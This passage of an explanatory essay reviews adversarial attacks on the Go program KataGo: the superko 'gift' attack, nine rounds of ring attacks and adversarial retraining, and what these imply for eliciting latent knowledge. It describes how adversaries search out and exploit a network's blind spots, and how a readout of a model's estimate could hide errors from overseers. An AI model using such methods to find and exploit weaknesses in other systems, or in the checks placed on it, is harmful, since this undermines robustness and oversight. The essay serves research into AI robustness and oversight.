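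KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden by superko. However, the recapture becomes illegal only after the adversary has taken the two stones, so the network must predict the ban before the input marks it. Similar shapes probably occur in many ordinary games where the rule makes no difference, in which case training would do little to correct the error.

More search largely prevents the gift attack, and the adversary's win rate falls steeply above 1,024 visits. The damage always follows within a few moves of the mistake, unlike in a ring attack, so a search soon finds it. Pelrine carried out the gift attack by hand only against KataGo without search, and his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

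Training also stopped this particular attack. After the developers added positions from it to the training data in February 2024, the gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the positions too, so ring training did not cause the weakness. The gift attack shows that KataGo has weaknesses besides rings, but this weakness looks much more like an isolated bug than the ring weakness does. Tseng and colleagues don't report retraining the gift adversary against the repaired network, so variants of the attack may remain.

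### Nine rounds of attack and defense

The official training relied on positions that people had collected. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a longer, automatic contest would exhaust the possible attacks. They started with the June 2022 network and the original ring adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were ordinary self-play. The official run used a far smaller share of adversary games.

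KataGo learned each defense quickly. With 256 visits, it soon won more than 95% of its games against the current adversary, but rarely all of them. It also retained what it had learned, and with at least 16 visits, each new version could typically beat all the earlier adversaries. Games from every previous round remained in the training data, which probably prevented forgetting. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion had imagined that a network that can't recognize rings in general might instead learn to avoid them in one corner, forget this when the attacker moved to another corner, and repeat this cycle forever.

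The adversaries therefore had to find new kinds of ring attack, and they varied mainly the group inside the ring.

| Round | The adversary's variation |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small living group inside, and a ring with an eye |
| 2 | A very large group inside |
| 4–6 | A small group at the edge of the adversary's own territory, which KataGo cuts off and surrounds when it enters |
| 7–8 | An inner group with one to three kos |
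| 9 | A diamond of four stones inside a square ring |

The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 had little success when KataGo used 16 or more visits. The ninth adversary beat those same versions of KataGo even at high visit counts, which suggests they had not become robust. The researchers think the training of the three weaker adversaries had become stuck.

The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final version of KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained only against opponents with up to 512 visits. Training the adversary, including all earlier rounds, took 26% as much computation as training the final KataGo.

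To a person, all these variations are the same problem, because capturing the inner group in time still saves the ring. This makes Tseng and colleagues' judgment that none is harder for people convincing, although they base it on an analysis of the games and report no trial with amateur players.

The researchers also tested the final KataGo against two adversaries from outside the nine rounds. One started from the early version that had not yet learned to build rings. It still learned to build them, but with rings held together by "bamboo joints", pairs of stones that an opponent normally can't separate. When the adversary threatens a joint, KataGo protects it and fills one of the ring's last liberties. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the original ring adversary and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

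The original adversary won 97% of its games against the June 2022 network at 4,096 visits. By comparison, these results suggest that the nine rounds protected KataGo when it searches more, though not completely, since the ninth adversary wins at much higher visit counts. It is hard to know how the other two would have done with more training, because the original adversary made little progress for a few hundred days of computation before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo with search.

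The ninth adversary also beat the official December 2023 network, which it had never played before, in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The two KataGo networks differ in design and had trained on different ring examples, yet they shared some of the remaining errors. This makes it less likely that each adversary only exploited a flaw specific to one network.

Over the nine rounds, KataGo's defensive training took 282 days of computation, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Such a collection is hard to produce because each round adds only the kind of ring that one adversary happened to find.

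The defense also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final version, which was still clearly superhuman.

### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 network is the most recent one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. The KataGo project began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but the researchers would have had to change their software to test them.

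In a more recent but undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, since nobody knows how to make a neural network reliable on such positions.

His main reason is the number of possible cases. Races to capture differ in how many liberties each group has, whether the groups share them, how large the eyes are, whether a ko is involved, and whether two, three or four groups are fighting. Six such features with only three possible values each would give 3⁶, or 729, combinations for every size and location of the ring. A network can learn most of them from examples and still fail on one combination in a large enough ring.

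Wu also describes an error that involves eyes instead of liberties. Players call an eye false if the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it. As a rule of thumb, an eye in the middle of the board is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. A ring called a two-headed dragon has two eyes that both look false by this rule, but it is alive because its stones also connect the long way around. A network that relied on the rule would wrongly judge the dragon dead, whereas double counting liberties would make a doomed ring look safe. Correcting one error would not necessarily correct the other.

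In the summer of 2026 KataGo released networks based on transformers. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results for rings. The change of design alone is a poor reason to expect the new networks to judge rings correctly, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues had trained earlier also misjudged them. A proper test would require training a new adversary against these networks, since earlier KataGo networks resisted old attacks and then lost to new ones.

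### A few bugs or many errors

Several of these results fit the idea that KataGo almost has the concept, apart from a few bugs. Training quickly removed each known attack, KataGo kept the repairs, and new attacks became narrower or worked less well against search. Almost all the adversaries ended up using rings, so KataGo's exploitable errors don't seem to be spread evenly over the game. But most of the adversaries had started from one that already built rings. Of the two that started from the earlier version, one learned to build rings and the other found the gift attack.

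The repairs generalized poorly, which is evidence that KataGo had many separate errors. A person who understands why one ring is in danger can apply the same reasoning to a larger ring or to one with a different group inside. KataGo repeatedly learned to handle one version and then lost to the next. A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because a large share of KataGo's games in the nine-round experiment were against ring adversaries. Those games lacked variety, but people seem to need much less variety than KataGo does.

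Wu's report that KataGo now judges most rings correctly is compatible with the high win rates of new adversaries. Suppose KataGo correctly judges 995 of 1,000 kinds of ring, so that a random test would measure its accuracy at 99.5%. An adversary that discovers one of the other five kinds, and can lead KataGo into it in half of its games, will still win about half the time. The win rates therefore show that serious errors remain, but not what share of rings KataGo misjudges.

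The results suggest that KataGo makes many errors within a limited family of positions. Through training, it has learned to judge many kinds of ring correctly, but apparently not a rule that covers rings in general. The gift attack exploits an error outside that family, and nobody knows how many other errors like it exist.

This is evidence against a strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, under which any capable learner must arrive at the human concept of a living group. It is weaker evidence against the idea that learners converge when their experience is varied enough, because self-play rarely trains a program to distinguish the human concept from KataGo's approximation. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also misjudge rings, so self-taught programs seem to converge with one another. However, they learned in very similar ways, and in this case they converged on something other than the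 human concept.

Training against more varied opponents could show whether broader experience leads to the human concept. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that use a population of strategies, which might discover ring attacks without human help and train KataGo to resist them.

### Reading out KataGo's estimate

The ring error also helps explain a problem from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. Suppose people try to find out what an AI model knows by fitting a readout that answers questions from the model's activations. They can fit it only on questions whose answers they can check, and different readouts may do equally well on those. One might give the model's own estimate, while another gives what a person would conclude from the same evidence. The two could then differ on questions that people can't check.

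None of the studies of ring attacks fitted such a readout, so applying the problem to KataGo is an inference from their results. If KataGo's network rates a doomed ring as safe, a readout that accurately reports the network's estimate will wrongly label the ring alive.

KataGo's ownership prediction is already close to such a readout. The same kind of output in Ju and colleagues' small convolutional network apparently assigned most of the rings to the wrong player.

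Testing the readout on ordinary positions would not reveal the problem. Suppose researchers fit it on 100,000 groups from normal games, and 50 of these are rings that KataGo misjudges. A readout that perfectly reproduced KataGo's estimate would lose only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy because of those rings. If it scored 97% overall, that loss would be too small to show whether KataGo had the human concept or an approximation that fails on rings.

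If correctly labeled rings were added to the fitting data, the readout might measure the human concept instead of the estimate behind KataGo's play. Wang and colleagues found channels in KataGo's network whose activations change when a ring is broken. A readout could use these channels to label rings correctly while KataGo still chose its moves as if the rings were safe. The readout might also learn only the kinds of ring in its examples, as KataGo did, and fail on a new kind.

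Researchers found the error in Go because an adversary searched for positions in which KataGo's judgment led to a loss. The rules settled who had won, and people could see from the board why KataGo was wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu are mainly concerned with questions that people cannot check in these ways, where a similar gap between a model's estimate and the human concept could be much harder to detect.
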